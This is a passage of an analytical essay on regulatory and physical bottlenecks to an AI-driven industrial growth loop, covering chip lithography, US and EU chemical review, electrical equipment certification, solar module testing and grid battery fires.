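How much that would matter depends on how many advanced chips the loop needs. Suppose one EUV scanner makes a million exposures a year, each wafer needs 20 exposures, and a wafer yields 50 large AI processors. The scanner then supports 2.5 million processors a year, enough for about 310,000 eight-processor servers. At Binder's central estimate of 130 workers per server, those servers could replace about 40 million workers. If the memory chips need as much scanner time as the processors, the figure falls to 20 million workers per scanner.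 The 65 scanners due in 2026 could then make enough chips each year to replace about 1.3 billion workers, so even a badly delayed lithography industry would supply enough scanners.

But the number of workers per server is very uncertain. If replacing a worker took a hundred times as much computing, the same 65 scanners would support only 13 million workers a year, about as many as American manufacturing employs. Chips could then severely limit the loop. Binder accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth a lot, though he expects costs to keep falling.

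Less advanced chips deserve more attention than they get in the dispute, because every robot joint, power converter and machine tool needs them. Their makers mostly use older scanners, which Nikon and Canon sell as well as ASML, and which can also be bought used. The supply of these scanners is therefore easier to expand than the supply of EUV scanners, but ASML's output of immersion scanners in 2026 will only be about the same as in 2025.

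New fabs also take years to reach mass production. The chipmaker TSMC took about 32 months from the start of construction at its plant in Kumamoto, Japan, and about three and a half years at its first plant in Arizona. Toolmakers can build equipment during construction, so these times overlap with the 26 months in the example above. Chip production today has lags several times longer than those in Binder's central case, and orders placed at the start of an industrial explosion would probably not produce many extra chips for two or three years.

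## New materials: the link where an agency must review first

A chip factory can install a new type of machine without a regulator's approval. But in the United States, nobody may make or import a new process chemical for the factory until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reviewed the substance or granted an exemption. The same rule covers new battery electrolytes, coolants and coatings. This makes new chemicals the clearest exception to the growth loop's light regulation. In the European Union, companies must submit safety data before they sell a new substance, but they rarely have to wait for a review.

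### The American review step by step

Suppose a company wants to make 100 tonnes a year of a new solvent for battery factories. The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, which Congress amended heavily in 2016, applies. The company first checks the TSCA Inventory, EPA's list of more than 86,000 substances. Substances on the list are "existing" and all others are "new", according to the Federal Register's *Certain New Chemicals Receipt and Status Information* (2026). Some entries are confidential, so the company may have to ask EPA whether its solvent is listed.

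If the solvent is new, the company must file a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before production. The notice describes the molecule, the planned volume and uses, and the likely exposure of workers and the environment. It includes any test results the company already has, but the Act does not require a minimum set of tests, so EPA's assessors often estimate toxicity from computer models and data on similar chemicals. They must consider reasonably foreseeable uses as well as intended ones.

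Before 2016, a company could start production when the review period ended, unless EPA objected. According to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, about 20% of submissions received a formal risk determination during that time. EPA dropped the rest from review and let them go to market. Now EPA must make a determination on every notice before the company can start production. EPA says this change increased its workload about fivefold. If EPA misses the deadline, it may have to refund the fee, but the company must still wait for the determination.

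EPA completed 2,299 notices between the 2016 amendments and July 2025:

| Outcome | Notices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed without restrictions | 787 | 34% |
| Allowed with restrictions | 1,016 | 44% |
| Prohibited, or not allowed until the company supplies more data | 23 | 1% |
| Withdrawn by the company | 473 | 21% |

EPA rarely refuses outright, and a federal appeals court struck down nine of the 23 orders in the third row. Some withdrawals may have been refusals in effect, since a company that expects a bad result can withdraw before EPA decides.

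EPA imposes restrictions through an order addressed to the company. It might require gloves and respirators, limit releases to water, or require a toxicity test once production passes a certain volume. The order does not bind competitors, so EPA usually follows it with a "significant new use rule", which requires anyone who wants to depart from the same conditions to file a notice. EPA published 64 such final rules in the first half of 2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's survey. In the same period, EPA found only 13 submissions "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk.

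Once production begins, the company tells EPA, which adds the solvent to the Inventory. Any other company may then make it, subject to the use rule. A loop could therefore produce a reviewed substance without limit.

### A 90-day review that takes years

The Act lets EPA extend the 90-day review by up to another 90 days. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews* explains that reviews often run longer because EPA asks applicants for permission to take more time. Applicants have little reason to refuse, since they cannot proceed without a decision.

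On 28 May 2026, EPA had 453 new chemicals under review. The American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), a trade association's tally, counts 416 of them past the 90-day deadline and 307 more than a year old. By EPA's own figures, 436 notices were open in July 2025. The agency had completed 216 in fiscal 2024 and 104 in the first nine months of fiscal 2025. At those rates, EPA would take two to three years to clear the open notices, and the average wait would be about as long if the queue stayed the same length.

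Companies cause some of that delay. Of the 436 open notices, 145 were waiting on companies that either owed EPA information or had yet to sign an order. EPA's capacity is also limited. Fees cover only part of its costs, so Congress largely determines how many assessors it can employ. At a Senate hearing in March 2026, Michal Freedhoff, who ran EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, said about a quarter of EPA's staff had left in the past year, according to National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026).

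A surge of new chemicals would overwhelm this system. If companies filed 2,000 notices in a year and EPA still completed 216, the queue would grow from 436 to about 2,200, which would take about ten years to clear at that rate. AI could do much of the assessors' work too, if EPA had the money and permission to use it. It could not shorten a 90-day feeding study in rats, although better computer models might replace some animal tests.

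### Registration in the European Union

The EU's law, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), has applied since 2007. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency, ECHA. Unlike an American notice, the registration must contain a prescribed set of data, which grows with the company's yearly tonnage:

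| Tonnes a year | Main data added at this level |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | Physical properties, skin irritation, a bacterial mutation test, toxicity to water fleas and algae |
| 10–100 | A 28-day animal study, toxicity to fish, a chemical safety report |
| 100–1,000 | A 90-day animal study, effects on unborn young, long-term effects on water life |
| Over 1,000 | Further studies of reproduction and long-term environmental effects |

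ECHA checks within about three weeks that the dossier is complete. If it is, the company receives a registration number and may start. ECHA can reject a dossier because a test is missing, but at this stage it does not decide whether the substance is safe. It later examines the quality of a sample of dossiers, often when the substances are already on sale. For the largest animal studies, the company submits a proposal and can normally sell the substance while ECHA considers the proposal.

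Registration is therefore closer to self-declaration than to product certification. It can still be slow and expensive, since the tests for a high tonnage take a year or more, but the laboratories that run them can expand with demand. A company can also register for ten tonnes, begin selling, and complete the longer studies before it reaches 100 tonnes.

REACH has two stricter procedures for substances known to be dangerous. Authorisation forbids the use of a listed substance after a set date unless the European Commission permits a particular use. Restriction bans or limits a substance for everyone. Both rely on evidence of harm, so they mostly affect older chemicals.

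The Commission promised a revision of REACH in 2020 and has postponed it several times. Drafts would have limited registrations to ten years and required registration for some polymers, which are now exempt. The Commission's scrutiny board rejected the supporting analysis in September 2025, and the Commission had made no proposal by the end of that year. Either change would add paperwork to the European route without making registration an approval process.

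### The dispute over faster American reviews

Chemical manufacturers argue that the American delays drive new chemistry abroad. John Carey, a manufacturer's regulatory director, told a House hearing in January 2026 that companies had filed 593 premanufacture notices in 2015 and only 154 in 2025. Mondaq's *House Subcommittee Holds Hearing On Legislation To Modernize TSCA* (2026) also reports the American Chemistry Council's claim that 70% of its members had introduced new chemicals outside the United States because of the delays. In a survey by SOCMA (2026), a trade association for specialty chemical makers, 70% of respondents said they had cancelled projects.

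Slow review may not explain all of the fall in notices. EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* records 589 notices in fiscal 2015. The number had fallen to 371 by fiscal 2018 and then halved to 178 in fiscal 2019, when EPA raised the fee for a notice from $2,500 to $16,000. The surveys also come from associations lobbying for a change in the law.

Health advocates answer that EPA already approves nearly everything. Tracey Woodruff, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, told the House hearing that since 2016 EPA had granted low-volume exemptions for more than 600 PFAS, a family of very persistent fluorinated chemicals. SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) reports that in August more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the Act, warning that children would face more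 exposure. The outcome figures support Woodruff's point that EPA seldom refuses, but they do not resolve the complaint about delay, because a three-year wait sets a company back even when EPA approves the chemical.

Both chambers of Congress drafted bills in early 2026. The House draft would limit reviews to the uses the applicant names and let EPA choose whether to issue an order when it finds a risk, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *House Releases Discussion Draft Of Legislation To Modernize TSCA* (2026). It would also let EPA exempt a chemical whose use has been approved by another country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. European registration might not qualify, because ECHA registers substances without approving them. The Senate draft is narrower and concentrates on new chemicals, according to Wiley Rein's *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026). It would create review tiers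 and more exemptions. Freedhoff objects in The New Lede's *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks* that some chemicals could then reach the market without any EPA review.

Congress postponed the amendments as the November elections approached and extended EPA's power to charge fees only until 11 December 2026, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). Democrats won both chambers. In *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, Aidala (2026) thought the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but would probably not change the rest of the Act.

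EPA can also review some chemicals ahead of others. In September 2025 it offered priority review to new chemicals for data centres and the equipment they depend on, including semiconductors. The applicant must show concrete planning for a project and "a tangible relationship" with someone involved in it, as quoted in Jones Day's *EPA Prioritizes TSCA Review of New Chemicals Used in Data Centers*. SEJ's *EPA Moves to Prioritize Review of New Chemicals for Data Centers* reports that advocates warned the policy could endanger workers and nearby communities. Five months after the offer, EPA had accepted only one chemical, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Offer to Prioritize Data Center Chemicals Finds Few Takers* (2026). This could be because a chemical maker may not know which data centre will use its product. Without more assessors, priority for some chemicals also means a longer wait for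 others.

### Ways to avoid the review

Many new materials never go through premanufacture review in the United States. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Premanufacture Notification* (2022) has separate exemptions for research and test marketing, and other rules add more. The EU's REACH regulation has similar exemptions.

| Route | United States | European Union | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known substance | No notice if it is on the Inventory | Each company still registers, but can share existing data | American use rules may restrict new applications |
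| Alloy | Counts as a mixture of its metals | Counts as a mixture of its metals | Each metal must itself be listed or registered |
| Finished article | No notice for substances imported inside one | No registration unless the article is meant to release the substance | Does not cover chemicals supplied separately |
| Research | No notice for small quantities under expert supervision | No registration below one tonne; a renewable five-year exemption for larger development work | No general sale |
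| Low volume | 30-day review up to 10,000 kg a year | No registration below one tonne | The American exemption covers only the company that applied |
| Polymer | Many stable polymers with large molecules need no notice | No registration of the polymer | European makers must ensure registration of the building blocks |

The first row matters most to a growth loop. Growth at Binder's rates requires no new chemicals, because the rates are based on 2017 production methods, although new chemicals could speed the loop up. Bans on existing chemicals would make agency review harder to avoid, because factories would then need new substitutes to keep doing what they do now.

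Low-volume exemptions matter a great deal to chip factories, which use small amounts of many specialised chemicals. EPA granted 164 exemptions in fiscal 2024 and denied 15, but Beveridge & Diamond report that the agency still misses the 30-day limit for reviewing them. EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations under the Toxic Substances Control Act* describes a further limit, set in December 2024, that makes new PFAS and other persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic chemicals ineligible. This is awkward for chipmakers because PFAS are common in the light-sensitive coatings they use to print circuits.

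### A new alloy

Suppose a company designs a new aluminium alloy for robot frames, with 5% magnesium, some manganese and 0.2% scandium. American and European rules both treat it as a mixture, so the alloy itself needs neither a premanufacture notice nor a registration. The company only needs to check the four metals. In Europe, it would have to register the scandium if it imported at least a tonne a year, enough for 500 tonnes of alloy. The same applies to a new steel. But an intermetallic compound, in which metals combine in a fixed ratio and a regular crystal, may count as a substance of its own.

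New alloys are therefore almost entirely exempt from chemical certification. Structural steel and pressure vessels still need approved materials, though robot frames and machine housings do not. Some approvals depend on tests that cannot be sped up. For metals that will carry loads at high temperature, testers hold samples under stress for 10,000 hours or more, which is about 14 months. A programme led by Idaho National Laboratory took 12 years to get Alloy 617, a nickel alloy for high-temperature reactors, into the American reactor construction code.

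### A perovskite solar cell

Lead-halide perovskites are crystals that contain lead and a halogen such as iodine. They absorb light so strongly that a layer half a micrometre thick is enough for a solar cell. One proposed fast-replicating solar design relies on them. Their legal status depends on where the crystals form.

Most manufacturers make the perovskite themselves, inside the panel, by coating glass with lead iodide and an organic salt that react to form the crystal. American rules exempt a substance from premanufacture notice if it forms during the manufacture of an article and undergoes no further chemical change, so the perovskite layer probably needs no notice. The ingredients do need to be on the Inventory. Lead iodide is an old chemical, but some of the organic salts are new enough that a manufacturer would have to check whether they are listed.

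If a company made perovskite powder and sold it to panel makers, the exemption would probably not apply, and the powder would need a notice if it was not on the Inventory. EPA requires the same for new lithium-ion cathode materials, which are comparable inorganic materials, even though many of them differ only slightly from older ones.

With a low-volume exemption, each company could make about one gigawatt of panels a year. The absorber weighs about 2 grams per square metre, so the yearly limit of 10,000 kg would cover 5 million square metres, enough for that output at 20% efficiency. EPA might refuse the exemption, however, because it already classes lead compounds as persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic for pollution reporting.

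European rules are similar. REACH exempts substances from registration if they form when a user applies other chemicals, as when paint hardens, and nobody sells them separately. A perovskite that forms on glass seems to qualify, although the manufacturer has to ensure that someone has registered the ingredients. A company that sold a tonne or more of perovskite powder each year would have to register it.

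A separate EU directive, RoHS, limits lead in electrical equipment to 0.1% of the weight of each homogeneous material. Halocell Energy, an Australian manufacturer, says its flexible modules pass because they contain only traces of lead. Whether a module passes depends on what counts as one material, since lead makes up about a third of the weight of a common perovskite but a tiny share of a whole module. RoHS exempts panels that professionals install permanently at a fixed site, so the limit does not apply to solar farms.

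Oxford PV, a British company with a factory in Germany, shipped its first commercial panels with a perovskite layer to an American customer in 2024. The panels entered the United States as finished articles, so the perovskite in them needed no notice. A company that made perovskite powder in Ohio could face a review lasting years, while a competitor abroad could ship the same substance inside a panel.

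### What AI-discovered materials add

AI can propose new materials far faster than EPA can review them. Google DeepMind's GNoME is a neural network that predicts whether a crystal would be stable. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant et al., 2023) reported 2.2 million candidate structures, including 381,000 it classed as the most stable. Outside laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures.

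The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. More than 18,000 of the candidates contained rare radioactive elements such as promethium, which are impractical for factory use. Many others were small variations on known crystals.

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tries to make such candidates. Its software chooses a recipe, robots mix and heat the powders, and another program identifies the product from its X-ray pattern. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that the software had often mistaken known compounds for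 new ones because it assumed that each metal had its own positions, when different metals actually shared the same positions at random. The criticism mainly concerns the claim of novelty, since the robots did make powders without human help.

Neither system is known to have put a material into commercial production. EPA reviews only what companies want to make and sell, so the length of the list is a poor guide to how many applications the agency will receive. Still, if one in a thousand GNoME candidates became a product, that would be 381 substances, about twice the number of notices EPA received in fiscal 2024.

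For most new materials, scale-up takes longer than the review. The US government's Materials Genome Initiative estimated in 2011 that a new material typically takes 10 to 20 years to go from first research to first use. Researchers made the first perovskite solar cell in 2009, and Oxford PV made its first commercial shipment 15 years later. Engineers spent those years making the cells efficient and durable and learning to coat large areas evenly. A two- or three-year review can run during the later part of that work.

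For small changes to known chemicals, however, the American review is probably the longest step. A supplier might develop a new coating ingredient for chip factories in only a year or two. AI could make review the longest step for many more materials. If robots and simulation cut a 15-year development to three years, the present American queue would take about as long as all the technical work, and companies would have a stronger reason to make new substances in Europe or anywhere else they could start sooner.

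## Solar modules, inverters and switchgear: approval by private laboratories

Private laboratories, rather than an agency like EPA, approve most electrical equipment in the United States. A growth loop would need their approval for equipment at nearly every American site. Every factory has switchgear, the breakers and switches that distribute power and cut it off after a fault. Every solar plant has modules (panels) and inverters, which turn the modules' direct current into the alternating current that most machines use.

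### How the law reaches the maker through its customers

OSHA requires employers to use approved electrical equipment, but it does not require makers to have their inverters tested. OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that makers still have good reason to get certified, because most of their customers are employers. The employer requirement covers 39 types of product. OSHA can fine employers for using unapproved equipment, and a European CE mark does not count as approval.

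Equipment can become approved in three ways:

- A Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory (NRTL) certifies or lists it.
- If no NRTL covers equipment of that kind, another federal agency or a local authority inspects it against the electrical code.
- If the maker built it for one particular customer, the maker judges it safe from test data, which the employer keeps for OSHA to inspect.

The third route could suit a company that builds an unusual switchboard for one factory, but it does not suit a company that sells a standard inverter to any buyer.

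The National Electrical Code also generally requires solar modules and inverters to have either a listing or a label from a field evaluation. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, revises this model code every three years, and it becomes law where a state or city adopts it. The local code official looks for the listing mark or field evaluation label and can refuse to let the owner switch the system on. *312 electrical testing labs*, a handout from the City of Boise, Idaho, explains the marks and refers readers to OSHA's list of laboratories. Electricity companies also usually want an inverter to be listed before they connect it to the grid.

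New editions of the code can require listing for more products. Black Box Innovations (2026), a Canadian manufacturer, says the newest edition requires certification of devices that stop electric car chargers and other large loads from overloading a building's supply. It adds that officials sometimes could not enforce such requirements in the past because too few qualifying products were on sale. The company sells these devices, so it benefits from strict enforcement.

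In a plant with no workers, OSHA's requirement loses most of its force, but the electrical code still applies.

### Equipment that a utility controls

Both sets of rules exempt most generating and distribution equipment under an electric utility's exclusive control. A utility can therefore install an unlisted inverter at its own solar farm. However, OSHA has separate safety rules for utility workers, and the utility will have its own purchasing requirements.

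An independent company's solar farm normally has to follow the code. For plants of at least 5 megawatts, recent editions allow an engineering review to establish that equipment meets relevant standards or industry practice if no listed or field-evaluated product is available. A new type of inverter may therefore be easier to use at a huge solar farm than in a warehouse's rooftop system. This helps a growth loop, which would probably get most of its solar power from large sites.

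### What listing involves

A maker first sends the laboratory drawings, a parts list and samples. Engineers review the construction, checking for instance that live parts are far enough apart and that plastics can withstand the expected heat. They then run type tests, in which a few samples represent the whole design. If the samples pass, the laboratory authorises the maker to put the laboratory's mark on production units.

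The laboratory must also inspect production, typically through several unannounced factory visits a year. If the maker changes a part or material, the laboratory decides which tests to repeat. A new plastic layer around the cells of a solar module may require new climate tests, while a new label may require none. Power Progress' *Forklift battery certification standards* (2026), a trade article, describes the same continuing obligations for batteries.

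Modules and inverters have separate standards. Both standards have "UL" in their names because they come from the organisation that began as Underwriters Laboratories, but any NRTL whose recognition covers a standard may test products against it.

UL 61730, the module standard, has one part on construction and one on testing. The tests check whether the module gives electric shocks when wet, overheats when partly shaded, or breaks dangerously under load. UL 61730 is an American version of an international standard, so a laboratory can often use one set of samples for several markets.

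UL 1741 covers inverters, including their shock and fire risks and their effect on the grid. For example, if the local network loses power, the inverter must stop feeding it within two seconds, because it could otherwise kill repair workers who believe the line is dead. Newer parts of the standard check that inverters stay connected through brief disturbances and help steady the voltage.

Switchgear and control panels come in too many variations for a laboratory to test each one. Under a common arrangement for industrial control panels, the laboratory approves the workshop that makes them. The workshop designs panels within the standard's rules, uses mostly certified components and applies the mark itself, and the laboratory's inspectors visit regularly. A growth loop could produce thousands of panel designs this way without submitting each one to the laboratory. The circuit breakers inside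 still need their own listings.

For equipment without a listing, the owner can pay for a field evaluation. An engineer visits the site, checks the equipment against the relevant standard, runs tests that will not damage it and attaches a label. Because every unit needs its own label, this is practical for a single imported press but not for a million inverters. A field evaluation also cannot show how a solar module will age, because aging tests take weeks and can ruin the sample.

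### The same inverter in Europe

In the European Union, the Low Voltage Directive covers equipment rated for 50 to 1,000 volts AC or 75 to 1,500 volts DC, which includes most solar modules, inverters and factory switchgear. Their manufacturers declare conformity themselves, and notified bodies have no role under the Directive.

Separate rules apply to connecting the inverter to the grid. A 2016 EU regulation sets out how generators must behave when voltage or frequency changes, and it lets grid operators rely on equipment certificates from accredited certifiers. Countries differ in how much they use these certificates. Germany normally expects one for the inverter and, for larger installations, another for the whole plant.

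| Where the inverter goes | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Factory roof, connected to the grid | Listing or field evaluation | Maker declares electrical safety; the grid operator may require an equipment certificate |
| Factory with no grid connection | Listing or field evaluation | Maker declares electrical safety |
| Solar farm under a utility's exclusive control | Utility decides | Maker declares electrical safety; the grid operator may require an equipment certificate |

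An inverter for a factory with its own isolated power supply therefore needs no certification in the EU, but in Ohio it normally needs a laboratory's approval. On a German roof, the same inverter needs certification for its behaviour on the grid but not for electrical safety.

### Six weeks in hot, damp air

The best-known test for solar modules is the damp-heat test in IEC 61215, an international standard for durability. The laboratory keeps modules at 85°C and 85% relative humidity for 1,000 hours, or about 42 days. It then checks whether they have lost more than a small percentage of their power and whether their insulation still works. Moisture that gets in can corrode metal contacts and loosen the layers. The test is particularly hard on perovskite cells because water damages them easily.

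Neither American workplace law nor the Low Voltage Directive requires solar modules to comply with IEC 61215, but buyers and lenders demand it, which makes it a de facto certification. The safety standard UL 61730 also borrows several of IEC 61215's ageing tests, including damp heat, so an American maker may need a long damp-heat test for its safety listing even if no buyer asks for one. A European maker that follows the equivalent standard can run the test in its own chamber.

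A 42-day test matters more when the industry is growing faster. The factory can keep making its old design during the test, but those modules lack the improvement. If output doubles every *T*, the modules made during a waiting period of length *t* are a share 1 − 2<sup>−*t*/*T*</sup> of all modules ever made by the end of that period. The last column uses an illustrative 120 days for the whole listing process.

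| Output doubles every | Growth in output over 42 days | Share of all modules made in those 42 days | Share made in 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 8% | 8% | 20% |
| Six months | 17% | 15% | 37% |
| Month | 158% | 61% | 94% |

The damp-heat test would hardly slow a growth loop in its early years. It causes only a minor delay with yearly doubling, and monthly doubling is more than ten times faster than Binder estimates for present production methods. If growth did become that fast, factories would make more than half of all the modules in the world during the test of one new design, and a design could be obsolete before it was approved.

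Spending more does not shorten a 1,000-hour test. Laboratories can age modules faster in hotter, wetter chambers, but extreme conditions may cause faults that would never occur outdoors and miss others that would. Makers can save time by testing several versions at once, so that they don't have to start again if one fails. Buyers could drop the test for some uses, since they don't need evidence that a module will survive for decades if it only has to last a year.

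### What laboratories can expand

Laboratories can easily add climate chambers. Suppose one chamber holds ten modules, each design needs two modules tested in damp heat, and the laboratory completes eight runs a year. One chamber can then handle 40 designs a year, and 25 chambers can handle 1,000, however many modules factories make from those designs. Engineers would be harder to find, but laboratories would need fewer of them if AI took over much of their work.

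The number of factory inspections grows with the number of factories. If the loop had 10,000 factories making listed electrical equipment and each needed four visits a year, the laboratories would need 200 inspectors, each making 200 visits a year. That seems manageable, and cameras could replace some visits. OSHA allowed remote inspections during the pandemic but ended that policy in July 2023, according to its list of memos.

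Laboratories can also use test benches they do not own. OSHA's *CPL 01 00 004*, the directive that has governed the programme since 2019, lets an NRTL accept tests that its staff witness elsewhere and data from organisations that are not independent. A large inverter maker could therefore run many tests in its own building, but it could not become the NRTL for its own products, because recognition requires complete independence from both makers and users. For the same reason, a single company that built and ran the whole loop would still need an outside laboratory.

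Laboratories usually quote prices and delivery times privately, and OSHA tells makers to ask them directly, so there is little public evidence on how long American makers wait. In Germany, there were too few private certifiers around 2021 and 2022 to issue the plant certificates that medium-sized solar installations needed, and owners of finished systems waited for permission to feed power into the grid. The government first let owners connect provisionally and supply the full certificate later, then exempted more installations in 2024. The certifiers had a strong incentive to expand, but training and accrediting people took longer than installing panels.

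### The small office that recognises laboratories

Until 1988, OSHA's rules required or implied that only two organisations, Underwriters Laboratories and Factory Mutual, could certify products. Rival laboratories complained that they were losing business, and OSHA opened the work to any laboratory that met its criteria. OSHA (2021) reports 23 nationally recognized testing laboratories (NRTLs) in 2021, and its *Definition and Requirements for a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory* (2024) reports 21 in late 2024. These totals understate capacity, because one laboratory may test at many sites.

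A laboratory applies to OSHA for recognition in particular test standards at particular sites. OSHA reviews its procedures, staff and equipment, normally visits, and publishes a preliminary finding for comment before it decides. Recognition lasts five years. About three organisations apply each year, and OSHA usually rejects two of them before any visit because they do not meet the programme's requirements. OSHA estimates that the application and first assessment cost about $44,500, which is probably less than the price of one large climate chamber.

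Time is the larger obstacle, because an established laboratory needs OSHA's permission for each new site and each additional standard, and getting it can take years. OSHA's *SolarPTL, LLC* (2023) concerns an Arizona solar laboratory that waited five years for permission to certify modules to UL 61730. Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Recognizes Norway Site for Product Safety Testing and Certification* (2026) reports that Nemko, a testing company, waited 27 months to add one site. PolicyRisk, a website that summarises federal notices, covers two other cases in *TÜV SÜD America Eyes Broader Safety Testing Recognition Role* and *UL Wants to Test Even More Stuff for OSHA*.

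| Laboratory | Request | Applied | OSHA's visit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarPTL | Certify modules to UL 61730 | December 2018 | August 2022 | Granted December 2023 |
| Nemko North America | Add a site in Norway | July 2024 | August 2025 | Granted October 2026 |
| TÜV SÜD America | Add a site in Japan | Not stated | April 2025 | Preliminary approval; comments due April 2026 |
| UL | Add three test standards | August 2025 | Not stated | Preliminary approval; comments due June 2026 |

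Part of this delay came from the laboratories, which had to correct faults that OSHA's staff found on all three visits. OSHA estimates that an application for a new site, including the visit, takes about 158 hours of government work, or four weeks for one person. Most of Nemko's 27 months must therefore have been spent on waiting or corrections.

OSHA's 2019 fee calculation assumes 8,352 staff hours a year for the whole programme, or about four full-time people. It also assumes 48 audits a year at 78 hours each, which take up 45% of that time. If the number of laboratory sites doubled and OSHA audited each as often, audits would take up 90%, leaving 10% for all other work, including new applications.

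This office could grow more easily than EPA's chemical programme because laboratories' fees cover its full costs, and Congress has repeatedly let OSHA keep the fees and spend them on the programme. It has shown little sign of expanding so far. OSHA's programme page still lists a fee schedule and directive from October 2019. The directive ended a scheme for satellite sites, so laboratories had to apply for recognition of each site they wanted to keep using.

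The changes in 2025 and 2026 were mostly administrative. In February 2026 OSHA removed 16 test standards that their publishers had withdrawn, according to PolicyRisk's *Modification to the List of Appropriate NRTL Program Test Standards* (2026). Lab Manager, a trade magazine, reports that OSHA replaced one of them with a standard that several laboratories could already use. OSHA is also considering closer alignment with the international standards for laboratories and certification bodies, which might reduce duplicate checks.

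Module makers can use another laboratory when one faces a five-year wait for OSHA. The laboratory's current OSHA entry, *SolarPTL, LLC*, also lists the older American module standard, so it may have been able to certify modules while it waited. Existing sites can add chambers and staff for standards they already cover. OSHA's slowness would matter more if the loop needed new testing sites every year, or if a new type of equipment needed a standard that few laboratories had permission to use.

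### When the mark is wrong

A mark is useful to an inspector only if it is genuine. In 2007 and 2008, American distributors recalled large numbers of counterfeit circuit breakers that carried a well-known brand name. Some could fail to trip when overloaded, which could start a fire. Laboratories use holograms and online databases to make counterfeiting harder, but an official who only glances at a label may miss a good copy. Counterfeiting might grow if the loop's demand for listed parts far exceeded supply.

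A genuine mark can also mislead if the laboratory did poor work. The maker chooses and pays the laboratory, and OSHA treats every NRTL recognised for a standard as equally capable, so a maker could look for the most lenient one. An experiment by the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that this worry is reasonable. When researchers assigned private auditors to factories at random and a central fund paid them, the auditors reported pollution far more truthfully than those whom the factories chose and paid. Testing laboratories have more to lose, because their business depends on officials trusting their mark, but they have a similar incentive to please the companies that pay them.

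OSHA's audits are the main public check on these private laboratories. They cover only part of a laboratory's work, and the agency can withdraw recognition if it finds serious failures. According to the Federal Register (2026), the German laboratory TÜV SÜD Product Services left the program in March 2026 because it chose not to renew its recognition, and it transferred its certificates to its American sister company.

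Rapid growth would strain the factory inspections most. Type tests cover a few samples, which a maker can build with unusual care. A plant that doubles its output every year keeps adding machines, suppliers and shifts, and any of these can make its products differ from the samples that passed.

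## Grid batteries: fire codes written after large fires

American laboratories test and list grid batteries, as they do inverters. Because a large battery can explode or burn for days, a local code official must also accept the fire protection at each site before the battery can be switched on. A growth loop that ran on solar power would need many such sites to keep its factories working at night.

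The danger comes from thermal runaway. If a lithium-ion cell has a defect, is damaged or overheats, reactions inside it can release heat faster than the cell can lose it. The heat speeds up the reactions, and the cell soon vents flammable gas containing hydrogen, carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. It may also heat the next cell enough to start the same process. Cutting off the air can put out flames but does not stop the reactions, so firefighters usually cool the surroundings and let the battery burn.

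### The explosion at McMicken

The McMicken battery in Surprise, Arizona, was small by present standards. *Equipment failure at McMicken Battery Facility*, a page by APS, the utility that owned the battery, gives its size as 2 megawatts and 2 megawatt-hours. Its cells, made by LG Chem, used nickel, manganese and cobalt (NMC) and stood in racks inside a walk-in steel structure.

On 19 April 2019 the battery facility began to smoke. Firefighters consulted the contractor and other experts, then opened the door to investigate. According to Claims Journal's *Report on Electric Storage Explosion Highlights Danger of a Growing Technology* (2020), a jet of flame shot about 75 feet out of the door a few minutes later, and two firefighters suffered traumatic brain injuries. Foskett's *UL FSRI releases report on battery facility explosion* reports that the blast sent eight firefighters to hospital.

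DNV GL, an engineering firm APS hired to investigate, concluded that an internal defect had sent one cell into thermal runaway and that the heat had spread through its whole rack. The structure's fire-suppression gas could not stop thermal runaway. Without ventilation, flammable gas from the cells built up until the open door disturbed it. *Battery Energy Storage System Cascading Thermal Runaway* (2021), a notice from the North American grid-reliability body NERC, includes photographs of one ruined rack and mostly intact racks nearby, which show that gas from a single rack had been enough to cause the explosion.

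The construction magazine ENR reported that LG Chem disputed DNV GL's analysis and conclusions in comments to Arizona regulators. Each side had an interest in where the blame fell. The cause of the first cell's failure remains contested, but the lesson about trapped gas does not depend on that cause. APS took two undamaged batteries offline and held back its plans for more storage, according to Claims Journal.

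### The fire at Moss Landing

The battery that burned at Moss Landing, California, was 150 times as powerful as McMicken. The energy company Vistra had installed the 300-megawatt battery in the former turbine hall of a power station. Like McMicken, it used NMC cells from LG. The hall held about 100,000 battery modules.

Batteries at Vistra's Moss Landing site caught fire on 16 January 2025 and burned until 18 January, according to *Moss Landing Vistra Battery Fire Response*, a timeline by EPA, which oversees the clean-up. The Los Angeles Times' *Another battery fire erupts at Moss Landing* (2026) reports that the fire displaced 1,200 people, though it seems to have injured nobody. EPA estimates that the fire damaged about 55% of the battery modules.

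KCBX's *Moss Landing battery fire clean-up enters final phase* (2026), a local radio report, says the California Public Utilities Commission had still not determined the cause of the Moss Landing fire in September 2026. Vistra had not found the cause by April either, according to Batteries International's *‘Too costly’ to repair part of California BESS after Moss Landing fire* (2026).

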